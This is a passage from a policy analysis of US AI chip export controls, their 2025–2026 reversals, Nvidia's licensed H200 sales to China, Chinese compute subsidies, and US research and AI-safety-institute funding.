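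The European Commission protested on the day of the announcement. It argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy AI chips without limits. Poland, which then chaired the Council of the EU, and Switzerland were both capped, and they raised their exclusion with Washington. Each capped government would have had to negotiate its own agreement to ease the limits, which could have deepened the split between EU members.

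### Would the caps have helped Chinese suppliers?

Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, partly because it covered technology already common in gaming computers. The gaming argument was weak because BIS had widened an existing exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centres could go to most of the world without an individual licence.

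The commercial objection was stronger. Microsoft stood to benefit from universal approval, yet it argued in February that caps on friendly countries such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates would lead them to buy from Chinese suppliers. Customers who build on one company's chips and software find it expensive to switch, so after a few years of limited supply the United States might lose a market for much longer.

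Defenders replied that China had little to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, who led BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. That equaled the caps of four countries combined, and Huawei's chips were weaker. Kessler was not defending the rule, which BIS had already abandoned, but his estimate suggests that the caps carried a small risk of pushing buyers to China in 2025 and a larger one later, as Chinese production grew. BIS had planned to review the allowances every year, which might have contained that risk.

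Supporters also argued that the rule would help against smuggling, because a worldwide licence requirement would at least have shown BIS where large orders went. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the rule and wanted the limit for small orders lowered. Under the rule's limit, thirty front companies buying 1,700 chips each could have obtained 51,000 in a year, more than a country's whole cap, without applying for a licence. BIS would have had the buyers' certificates, but front companies could have given false information in them.

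Neither side could show how many sales the caps would have prevented, because that depended on how quickly operators gained approval, and no operator had the chance to try the new system at scale.

### Eighteen months of uncertain law

By 29 January 2025 the Census Bureau, which collects export data, had prepared for the rule by creating filing codes for approved operators, described in *New BIS License Types C76* (2025). In February Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) noted that the rule appeared to have support in both parties but that its future under Trump was unclear. In April seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw the rule.

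On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, tell its officers not to enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Commerce cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie see this as support for their argument about undefined harm, because the department did not discuss the misuse that the rule was supposed to stop. The administration was replacing a published formula with deals between governments and companies. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of BIS's announcement, and Nvidia announced there that it would sell 18,000 chips to Humain, a state-owned AI company.

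But the rule stayed in the federal code, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision that Congress's audit office, the GAO, issued at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren, noted that the announcement existed in two versions, one saying that Commerce had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. The GAO concluded on 12 May 2026 that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

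The most awkward gap concerned Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement that covered them into a new section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), so when BIS said that it would not enforce the rule, it was unclear whether the older requirement still applied. BIS took more than a year to confirm that the requirement had never lapsed, in guidance of 31 May 2026 covered by Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS's careless withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule had weakened an older control, because until that guidance an exporter selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could have wrongly concluded that it no longer needed a licence.

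White House reviewers received a replacement in February 2026, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also introduced new controls on remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the deleted parts include several licence exceptions and the entry for model weights. BIS kept the exception for chips that companies ship abroad for manufacturing, and its claim of worldwide authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

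### What credibility is worth to a data centre

A company that wanted 5,000 H100s for a new data centre in Malaysia would have had four different legal positions in under two years.

| From | Position of a Malaysian-owned buyer |
|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | No licence needed |
| January 2025 | Licence needed from 15 May, counting towards a national cap |
| May 2025 | The same duty on paper, with a promise not to enforce it |
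| November 2026 | Licence needed, with no national cap |

A large data centre can take about two years to plan and build, so this company could not have known at the start which rules would apply when its chips arrived. Rogge and Reichardt's idea of credibility covers this problem, which harms companies whether the rules are strict or lax. Even a strict rule lets a company choose another site or pay for compliance, as long as the rule lasts. A promise not to enforce a rule gives a company less certainty than a repeal, because a later official can withdraw the promise.

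Credibility also determines whether the security standards spread. Suppose meeting them costs an operator 30 million dollars, and approval is worth 50 million in extra business if the caps last and nothing if they do not. An operator that sees an 80% chance of the caps lasting expects to gain 10 million dollars (0.8 × 50 − 30) and invests. Under the same caps and standards, an operator that has watched a similar rule disappear within four months, and sees a 40% chance, expects to lose 10 million and waits.

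The rule linked its aims through one licence, which made the standards depend on the chip caps, so both ended together. Nvidia and the European Commission had objected mainly to the limits on chips. The control on model weights had a separate entry in the regulations, so BIS could have kept it while dropping those limits, but its decision in May 2025 suspended both.

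## 2025 and 2026: chip sales to China, the US revenue share and China's subsidies

As BIS withdrew the Diffusion Rule in the spring of 2025, the Trump administration also changed the older controls on China. In April it stopped sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. By December it was willing to license the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the proceeds. By then, however, Beijing had begun to restrict American chips. In 2026 China's import policy limited Nvidia's sales there more than American export policy did.

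### From the H20 to the H200

The 2023 limits relied on total processing performance (TPP), which measures calculation alone. The H20 could move data to and from its memory at about 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100, and memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model answers questions. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia could not easily sell its large stock elsewhere and took a charge of $4.5 billion.

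In July the administration promised to grant the licences after all. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China.

Few sales followed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter to April.

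On 8 December 2025, some weeks after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times the H20's. In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing licences for chips of this class by default and began to review each application. Among other things, a seller had to show that the sales would not cause a shortage for American buyers and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips. For each chip model, the total computing power shipped to China could be at most half of that shipped to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred.

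### What reached China

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records for AI chip sales to China. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, of which nearly 580,000 were H200s (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon classes as Chinese military companies. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

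Deliveries began only in the summer of 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Nvidia's results. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so 10,000 of them could train a model past the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month.

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of how many chips it sold to China. In the quarter to July, H200 sales to China were less than 1% of its 89 billion dollars of data-centre revenue, or under 890 million dollars. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China licensed chips of the H200's generation worth 2.4 billion dollars, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost about 27,000 dollars, the price Reuters reported at the end of 2025, Nvidia sold at most about 120,000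 chips over the two quarters, about a fifth of the H200s that BIS had licensed.

AsiaOne also carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At the same price, they would be worth about $16 billion, roughly five times the sales Nvidia had reported. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

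The United States is understood to allow each Chinese company up to 100,000 H200s. But China issues import licences case by case, and most of each company's allowance has to stay outside the mainland, as James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Hong Kong does not have enough power for all the chips kept outside the mainland, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

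On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who was briefly standing in for Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had already written off 400 million dollars of surplus H200 stock, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). In early December American licences covered hundreds of thousands of chips, but Chinese permits were scarce and Nvidia expected no sales of these chips to China that quarter.

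### A fee on a security licence

Officials are supposed to base export licence decisions on whether a sale would harm national security. When the government collects a quarter of the price, it also loses revenue by refusing. At 27,000 dollars a chip, refusing an order for 10,000 H200s would cost it about 67 million dollars. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three unnamed people, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. This does not show that the fee was the motive, since the president had already decided to allow the sales.

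Huang described the negotiation to two House committees on 1 December 2026. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the transcript that Trump asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25%. Huang's account includes no estimate of the security risk that could have been the basis for these figures. He also called access to China "a big gift" to his company and estimated that the market Nvidia had left behind was worth about 100 billion dollars a year.

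The controls also became part of trade negotiations with China. Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. In August 2025 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips" and that the government should not gamble with security to raise revenue. In September BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by Chinese organisations on its lists. China responded in October with broad licence requirements for rare earths. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, both governments suspended these measures for a year.

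Economists might defend the fee as a tax on a harmful product, because it raises the price for Chinese buyers, who then buy fewer chips, and brings in money for the American public. This reasoning works well for pollution, where each extra unit does a similar amount of harm, but less well for AI chips if most of the danger comes from a few large clusters. The buyer with the most worrying plans may also be the one most willing to pay. If Nvidia absorbs the fee instead, it loses earnings that help fund its research, a concern American chip makers had raised since 2022.

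The legal objection is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo and so was not a fair fee for using the harbour. A share of the sales price has the same defect. Huang called the 25% a "licensing fee for inspecting the technology", but a laboratory's inspection work does not increase with the price of the chip.

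The administration got around this with an import tariff, which the Constitution allows. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could bring the chips into the United States for testing, pay a 25% tariff, and then send them to China. A critic could argue that the tariff applies to the chips only because they are about to leave again. Nvidia would be the obvious company to challenge the tariff in court, but Huang told Congress that it would comply with a fee that went through the proper procedures and covered the whole industry. He also said that Nvidia had never before paid the government a share of its revenue, which suggests that the 15% on the H20 raised nothing. A 25% charge on the autumn quarter's $2.4 billion of sales would come to about $600 million.

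The reversals also damaged US credibility. Within five months of 2025, the US government blocked H20 sales to China, allowed them and then imposed a charge on them. Chinese companies making multi-year data centre plans had reason to consider a domestic chip that was weaker but that US officials could not withdraw.

### China's instruments

China's policies in these years were more concrete than the plan of 2017. Four of them bear directly on AI chips.

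| Instrument | Who provides it | Size or rule |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund | Central government and state banks | Third round, May 2024: 344 billion yuan (about 47 billion dollars) |
| Compute vouchers | Cities | Beijing: up to 30% of compute costs, 100 million yuan a year. Shenzhen: up to 50%, 500 million yuan a year |
| Cheap power | Provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Up to half off electricity for large data centres that use domestic chips |
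| Limits on foreign chips | Central government | New state-funded data centres may use only domestic AI chips |

The fund supports supply by investing in chip factories and in the companies that equip them. The power discount and the limits on foreign chips create demand for what those factories make. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the limits required state-funded projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case.

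The full power discount more than offsets the cost of the extra electricity that Chinese chips use. The Financial Times reported that they need 30 to 50% more electricity than the H20 to produce the same amount of text. If a data centre with Nvidia chips spends 100 yuan on electricity for a job, one with domestic chips would spend about 140 yuan at the normal price but only 70 with the full discount. The discount does not help developers whose software runs poorly on domestic chips.

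The vouchers are small by comparison. If every recipient claimed the maximum rate, Beijing's budget would support about 333 million yuan of computing a year, and Shenzhen's would support a billion. ByteDance alone reportedly planned to spend about 85 billion yuan on AI processors in 2026. The vouchers can help a start-up, but they hardly affect the companies that train China's largest models.

Computing vouchers can also work against the limits on foreign chips, because they raise demand for computing while the limits reduce the supply of good chips. Where capacity is short, some of the vouchers' value goes to chip owners through higher prices.

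### Chip makers against AI developers

Chinese chip makers need customers who will put up with early faults, report them and adapt their software. Such customers are easier to find when better foreign chips are unavailable. Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI chips, increased its revenue more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, to about 2.9 billion yuan.

This protection makes work harder for China's AI developers. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried, with official encouragement, to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. After repeated technical failures, it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for answering users' questions. Training is harder for a new chip because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and one fault can interrupt the whole run. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026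 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote far more to research.

The licence records also support this. Companies would probably not have applied to send 3.4 million American chips to China if they had expected Chinese chips to satisfy their customers there.

Beijing wants both self-sufficiency in chips and leadership in AI, but these goals conflict in the short run. In Rogge and Reichardt's terms, the inconsistency is in the strategy, so better-designed vouchers or power discounts cannot remove it. The import licences are a compromise that lets the largest developers import some H200s, presumably for work that domestic chips do badly, and leaves the rest of the market to Chinese suppliers.

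### Do the controls help Chinese chip makers or hold back Chinese AI?

Nvidia and other critics say the export controls speed up the rise of Chinese competitors. Supporters say the controls hold back Chinese AI by denying it computing power. Both claims can be true, and the figures for 2025 and 2026 give some support to each.

Chinese chip output has grown quickly. According to figures from the market researcher IDC, which Reuters published in 2026, Huawei shipped about 800,000 chips in 2025, and all Chinese suppliers together had about 41% of a domestic market of 4 million. Huawei's total is four times the maximum that Kessler had forecast to Congress in June 2025. The two figures may not be comparable, since IDC's includes weaker models and probably chips that Huawei assembled from stockpiled parts. Even so, Kessler's forecast was a poor guide to how many chips Chinese customers could buy.

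Quality has improved less. TPP allows a comparison, although it ignores memory and software:

| Chip | TPP | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | Made for China; few sales since April 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | about 8,000 | Huawei's new chip for 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | Huawei's leading chip in 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | American licences since December 2025 |
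| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | Barred from China |

Huawei's chip for 2026 has a lower TPP than its predecessor, the 910C, partly because the 910C joins two pieces of silicon in one package. The new chip's manufacturer also has to work without ASML's most advanced machines, and since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need.

The gap in total computing power is even wider. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei produced 5% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. He expected this to fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2025 that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about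 15%. Epoch could identify only a minority of the world's clusters.

Chinese models trail by less than those figures suggest. Epoch AI found that since 2023 the best Chinese models had lagged the best American ones by about seven months on average. DeepSeek acknowledged in December 2025 that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. The shortage of computing power therefore handicaps Chinese developers, but they make up for much of it with efficient methods, published research, and chips rented in other countries.

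The critics' claim is strongest about demand, because American rules on chips bring Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. American rules on chip-making machines, however, limit what Huawei can produce. Licensing the H200 while keeping the machine controls could in theory have won those customers back, but it has mostly failed because Beijing would not let the chips in. Beijing's refusal suggests that China's drive for domestic chips no longer depends on American restrictions. That drive also began before the restrictions, since the first round of the national chip fund dates from 2014.

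The controls may still have contributed to China's shift to domestic chips. If Washington had never cut off chip supplies, Chinese officials might have distrusted them less, and companies such as Alibaba would have had less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. No data can separate the effect of the controls from that of China's own policy. The evidence best supports the view that the controls sped up a substitution China wanted anyway, and that restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory are keeping the substitutes scarce and weak for now.

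### Who gains from compute subsidies as computing gets cheaper

So far the question has been which chips a subsidy buys. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, whose model takes its examples from Beijing and Shenzhen, asks who keeps the money. It has one provider of a general AI model and two firms that build competing products on it, as the legal companies Harvey and Thomson Reuters do with OpenAI's models. The players move in order:

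1. The provider sets one price for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a firm's own data, and another for each use of the finished product.
2. Each firm decides how much data to prepare and use. More data makes a better product, but costs rise with the square of the amount, both for the firm that prepares the data and for the provider that supplies the computing power.
3. The firms see each other's quality and set their prices.
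4. Consumers buy.

Demand for firm *i*'s product, when firm *j* is its rival, is

d_i = 1 − p_i − θp(p_i − p_j) + q_i + θq(q_i − q_j)

where p is price and q is quality. The number θp measures how readily customers leave for a cheaper rival, and θq how readily they leave for a better one. A government raises θp by making firms show their full prices, and θq by punishing false claims about what a product can do.

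A compute subsidy always makes consumers better off, because the provider cuts the price of fine-tuning and the products improve. The gain exceeds the public money spent only if the sum of the provider's compute cost and twice the firms' cost of preparing data is low. Stronger price competition helps consumers only if that sum is high. It lowers prices but also reduces what a firm can earn from a better product, and when quality is cheap to produce, the lost quality outweighs the lower price. Stronger quality competition always helps consumers.

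An example with invented numbers shows the pattern in the model's equations. Both competition measures are 1, the cost of preparing data is 0.6, and the compute cost falls tenfold, from 3 to 0.3.

| Policy and effect | Expensive compute (3) | Cheap compute (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% subsidy: consumers' gain per yuan spent | 0.60 yuan | 1.05 yuan |
| 50% subsidy: consumers' gain per yuan spent | 0.48 yuan | 0.99 yuan |
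| 30% subsidy: profit of the two product firms | down 3% | up 6% |
| Price competition (θp) raised from 1 to 1.5: consumers' total gain from the market | up 10% | down 3% |

As computing gets cheaper, subsidies go from wasteful to barely worthwhile, and price-competition rules go from helpful to slightly harmful. A moderate subsidy does better than a generous one, because at high rates firms train on so much data that the extra improvement isn't worth the cost. These numbers can't be used to judge whether Shenzhen's actual 50% rate is too high, because nobody has measured the costs that would decide it.

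The provider gains from a subsidy in every case, but the two firms that build products may lose, as they do here when computing is expensive. Cheaper fine-tuning pushes both firms to spend more on data, neither gets ahead, and the provider can charge more for each use of a better product. Quality-competition rules also reduce the firms' profits and raise the provider's. A city that wants to help small application developers may therefore mostly help the company whose model they use.

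Several assumptions limit what the model can show about China. It assumes a single provider, whereas Chinese firms can choose among many AI models, some of them free to download. It includes the cost of computing power for fine-tuning but not for answering questions, which now takes up much of the computing that AI companies pay for. It judges whether a subsidy is worthwhile only by consumers' gains, so a government that also values its own companies' profits would judge subsidies more favorably. It also assumes the provider can always buy more computing power at a known cost. If export controls or import limits make chips scarce, a subsidy may raise their price without producing more training.

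The paper recommends subsidies for health care because medical data is expensive to prepare, but its equations, which are the better guide, imply that subsidies work worst when data is expensive.

### Have the controls harmed talks on AI safety?

The controls may also make it harder for the two governments to work together on the dangers of AI, but the two still held talks on AI after the US tightened them. BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023, and two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised the risks of the most advanced AI. That November Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024.

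Chinese officials used part of the Geneva meeting to protest against American restrictions on their AI industry, and the two governments announced no second round while Biden was in office. Other disputes also disrupted talks between them. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. That November, with the chip controls fully in force, Biden and Xi still affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

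After that, the United States was at least as reluctant as China to cooperate on AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the joint statement and the United States did not, for reasons unrelated to chips. When Trump and Xi met in October 2025, the Chinese account listed AI among possible areas of cooperation, but the White House's summary left it out. The licences for the H200 followed within weeks. If export controls had been the main obstacle, relaxing them would probably have led to some offer on safety, but neither government presented the chip sales as linked to one.

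The export controls have probably made the talks more bitter and given Beijing a standing complaint. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international organisation for AI and complained about chip shortages in the same speech. But there is no public evidence that the controls prevented any particular agreement, and the negotiators' papers, which might settle the question, have not been released.

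There is also an argument for using the controls in such talks, because China wants them removed and could offer safety commitments in return. In 2025 the United States used some of that leverage to obtain rare earths and a share of Nvidia's revenue. China's import limits have since weakened the remaining leverage, at least for chips in the H200's class.

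## 2025 and 2026: research budgets, public compute and security rules for science

While most attention was on the chip trade with China, the White House asked for more research into how AI systems work and how to control them. It also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF), one of the main public funders of university science, by more than half. Congress refused most of the cuts. It funds the NSF, the standards institute NIST and the export-control agency BIS through a single yearly spending bill, so three of the instruments compete for money in the same negotiation.

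### The Action Plan and the budget

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. Its roughly 90 measures included research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, robustness against attack, and evaluation (testing what models can do). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead new programmes with NSF and the Commerce Department, according to *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* by the advocacy group ARI. These aims had support in both parties. A House Science Committee (2026) briefing noted that many of the plan's measures matched the recommendations of a bipartisan House task force from 2024.

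The plan included no funding. Less than two months earlier, the president had asked Congress to cut NSF's 2026 budget by 57%. Under this request, NSF would have held its AI spending at about $655 million and cut nearly everything else much more deeply. That would have protected research labeled as AI, but research on interpretability and testing also draws on statistics, neuroscience and psychology, which the request did not protect.

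The figures below are in billions of dollars, for financial years that begin the previous October.

| | 2025 budget | 2026 request | 2026 law | 2027 request | 2027 House bill | 2027 Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 9.06 | 3.9 | 8.75 | about 4 | 7 | 8.8 |
| NIST | 1.16 | about 0.8 | 1.85 | 0.85 | about 1 | 1.1 |

Congress restored about 94% of the cut the president proposed to NSF's 2026 budget. The House passed the spending bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and the president signed it in January 2026. NSF's main research account stayed at its 2025 level of $7.18 billion, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary.

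NIST's budget rose by 59% in 2026, but $662 million of it paid for construction and community projects that members of Congress had chosen, many of them unrelated to NIST's work, according to APS News (2026), the American Physical Society's newspaper. Without those projects, NIST had about $1.19 billion, 2% more than the year before. The White House put its 2027 request for NIST at 54% below the 2026 budget, but the difference is about 28% if the projects are excluded.

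Congress allotted $55 million of NIST's budget to AI research and measurement, and $10 million to CAISI, the institute's AI testing centre. A group of House members asked for full funding again in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), citing interpretability and testing among their reasons.

The 2027 budget was still undecided in early December 2026. The president again asked for about $4 billion for NSF. The House bill would provide $7 billion, 20% less than in 2026, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The Senate's draft appeared only in November and would raise NSF's budget slightly, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). A stopgap law funds the agencies until 11 December.

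Export control did better than research in the budget. BIS received $235 million for 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million, an increase of 76%. The same draft would raise NSF's funding by less than 1%. NSF's budget would still be about twenty times as large, so this isn't a straight trade, but senators clearly thought enforcement was the area short of money. They may have been right, since BIS struggled to explain its own rules in 2025 and 2026.

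### What a budget total buys

Restoring an agency's budget does not guarantee as many new grants as before. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and pays each five-year, $1 million grant in yearly instalments of $200,000. It can support 500 grants at a time and start 100 new ones each year. If the government then tells it to pay new grants in full at the start, it still owes $80 million that year on 400 older grants, which leaves $20 million, enough for 20 new ones. With the same budget and number of applicants, a young researcher's chance of winning a grant that year falls by four-fifths. In 2025 the White House budget office pressed for upfront payment, especially at the National Institutes of Health.

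Control over research money also changed. NSF cancelled more than a thousand existing grants in the spring of 2025. In September 2026 the House passed a stopgap bill that would pause a plan to give political appointees control of science grants, according to Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which lobbies for research funding, warns that the administration can still delay or redirect money Congress approves unless the law sets stronger conditions. The House bill also raised the budget of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, by $50,000, although the administration had just removed the board.

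These events created much the same uncertainty for someone deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate in AI safety as the changing chip rules did for a data centre in Malaysia. The money arrived in 2026, but after two requests in a row to halve NSF's budget, nobody could be sure it would continue in 2029.

### Computing power for academics

Many experiments on AI safety need large amounts of compute. The main American scheme for academics is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF has run as a pilot since January 2024. Researchers apply for time on machines that federal agencies and companies provide. In September 2026 NSF set up a centre to run the scheme. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will operate the centre jointly, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). *The National Science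 Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes the centre's purpose as widening access to computing power and other resources.

Horizon, the NSF supercomputer at Austin, is designed to have 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, equal to about 9,000 H100s by total processing performance. In 2025, xAI already had about 200,000 chips, mostly H100s, in one cluster. A team with a tenth of Horizon would need more than ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, and most academic teams will get a much smaller share.

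How much this matters depends on the research. A group studying the inner workings of a downloadable model may need only a few dozen chips, but one studying how dangerous behaviour emerges during the training of a leading model can't do that work on Horizon and needs a company to give it access.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is much larger. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government page, lists 15 federal agencies in it. The department's planned Solstice machine at Argonne National Laboratory is to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, giving it more computing power than xAI's cluster had in 2025. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly backed research, and on the same day the president's science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in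 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

Genesis funds science done with AI, in fields such as fusion and materials, which is different from research on whether AI is safe. Neither Genesis nor NAIRR has announced a share of computing time for safety work. NAIRR's first call for proposals, in 2024, gave priority to safe and trustworthy AI, but that is a weaker commitment than a reserved share. Britain has gone further by promising its AI Security Institute priority access to the national AI supercomputers, including the 5,448-chip Isambard-AI in Bristol.

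Universities are also pooling their own machines. In October 2026 the White House announced a computing consortium of 15 universities in ten southern and central states. The $1 billion mentioned in *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* (Gregory, 2026) is money the universities had already invested between them, and equals about 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter of 2026.

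### Testing bodies as research funding

A law that makes developers test their models for dangerous abilities works only if someone knows how to test for them. Biden's 2023 executive order had this weakness because NIST had not yet written its testing guidance. Governments have since paid a few public bodies to develop such tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute, the best known, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has a budget of about £66 million a year. Britain has no general law on advanced models, so the institute tests them under voluntary agreements with developers and publishes much of what it finds. It also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which supports work on keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions. The project opened in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants.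 Its funders include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI. Roughly speaking, their money buys more research for each pound of British taxes, but it also gives the companies a stake in a programme that may produce unwelcome findings about their models.

The American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The $10 million is about 2% of what the Senate wants to give BIS. Under the Diffusion Rule, the centre was to help decide which models were advanced enough to need export controls on their weights.

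### When the name, the leaders or the remit change

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, with different results. Britain renamed its institute in February, said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. The new name changed very little for research on the most serious risks. The institute kept its budget and testers, and the Alignment Project started five months later.

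In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the autumn of 2026, after the president adopted "super intelligence" as the official term for AI, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its current duties are to write voluntary guidelines, make testing agreements with developers, assess models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, compare American models with those of rivals, and protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

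That last duty is in tension with another part of the centre's work. The centre belongs to a network of ten governments' testing bodies, including the EU's, that tries to agree on how to evaluate models. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* sets out what they agree on so far. European officials may reasonably wonder whether an American proposal on test methods is based on science or on a wish for lighter rules.

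The more damaging changes came in 2026, and the name had nothing to do with them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes three in as many months:

- In April the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days.
- In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page section on the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.
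- In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November, when two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials there could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

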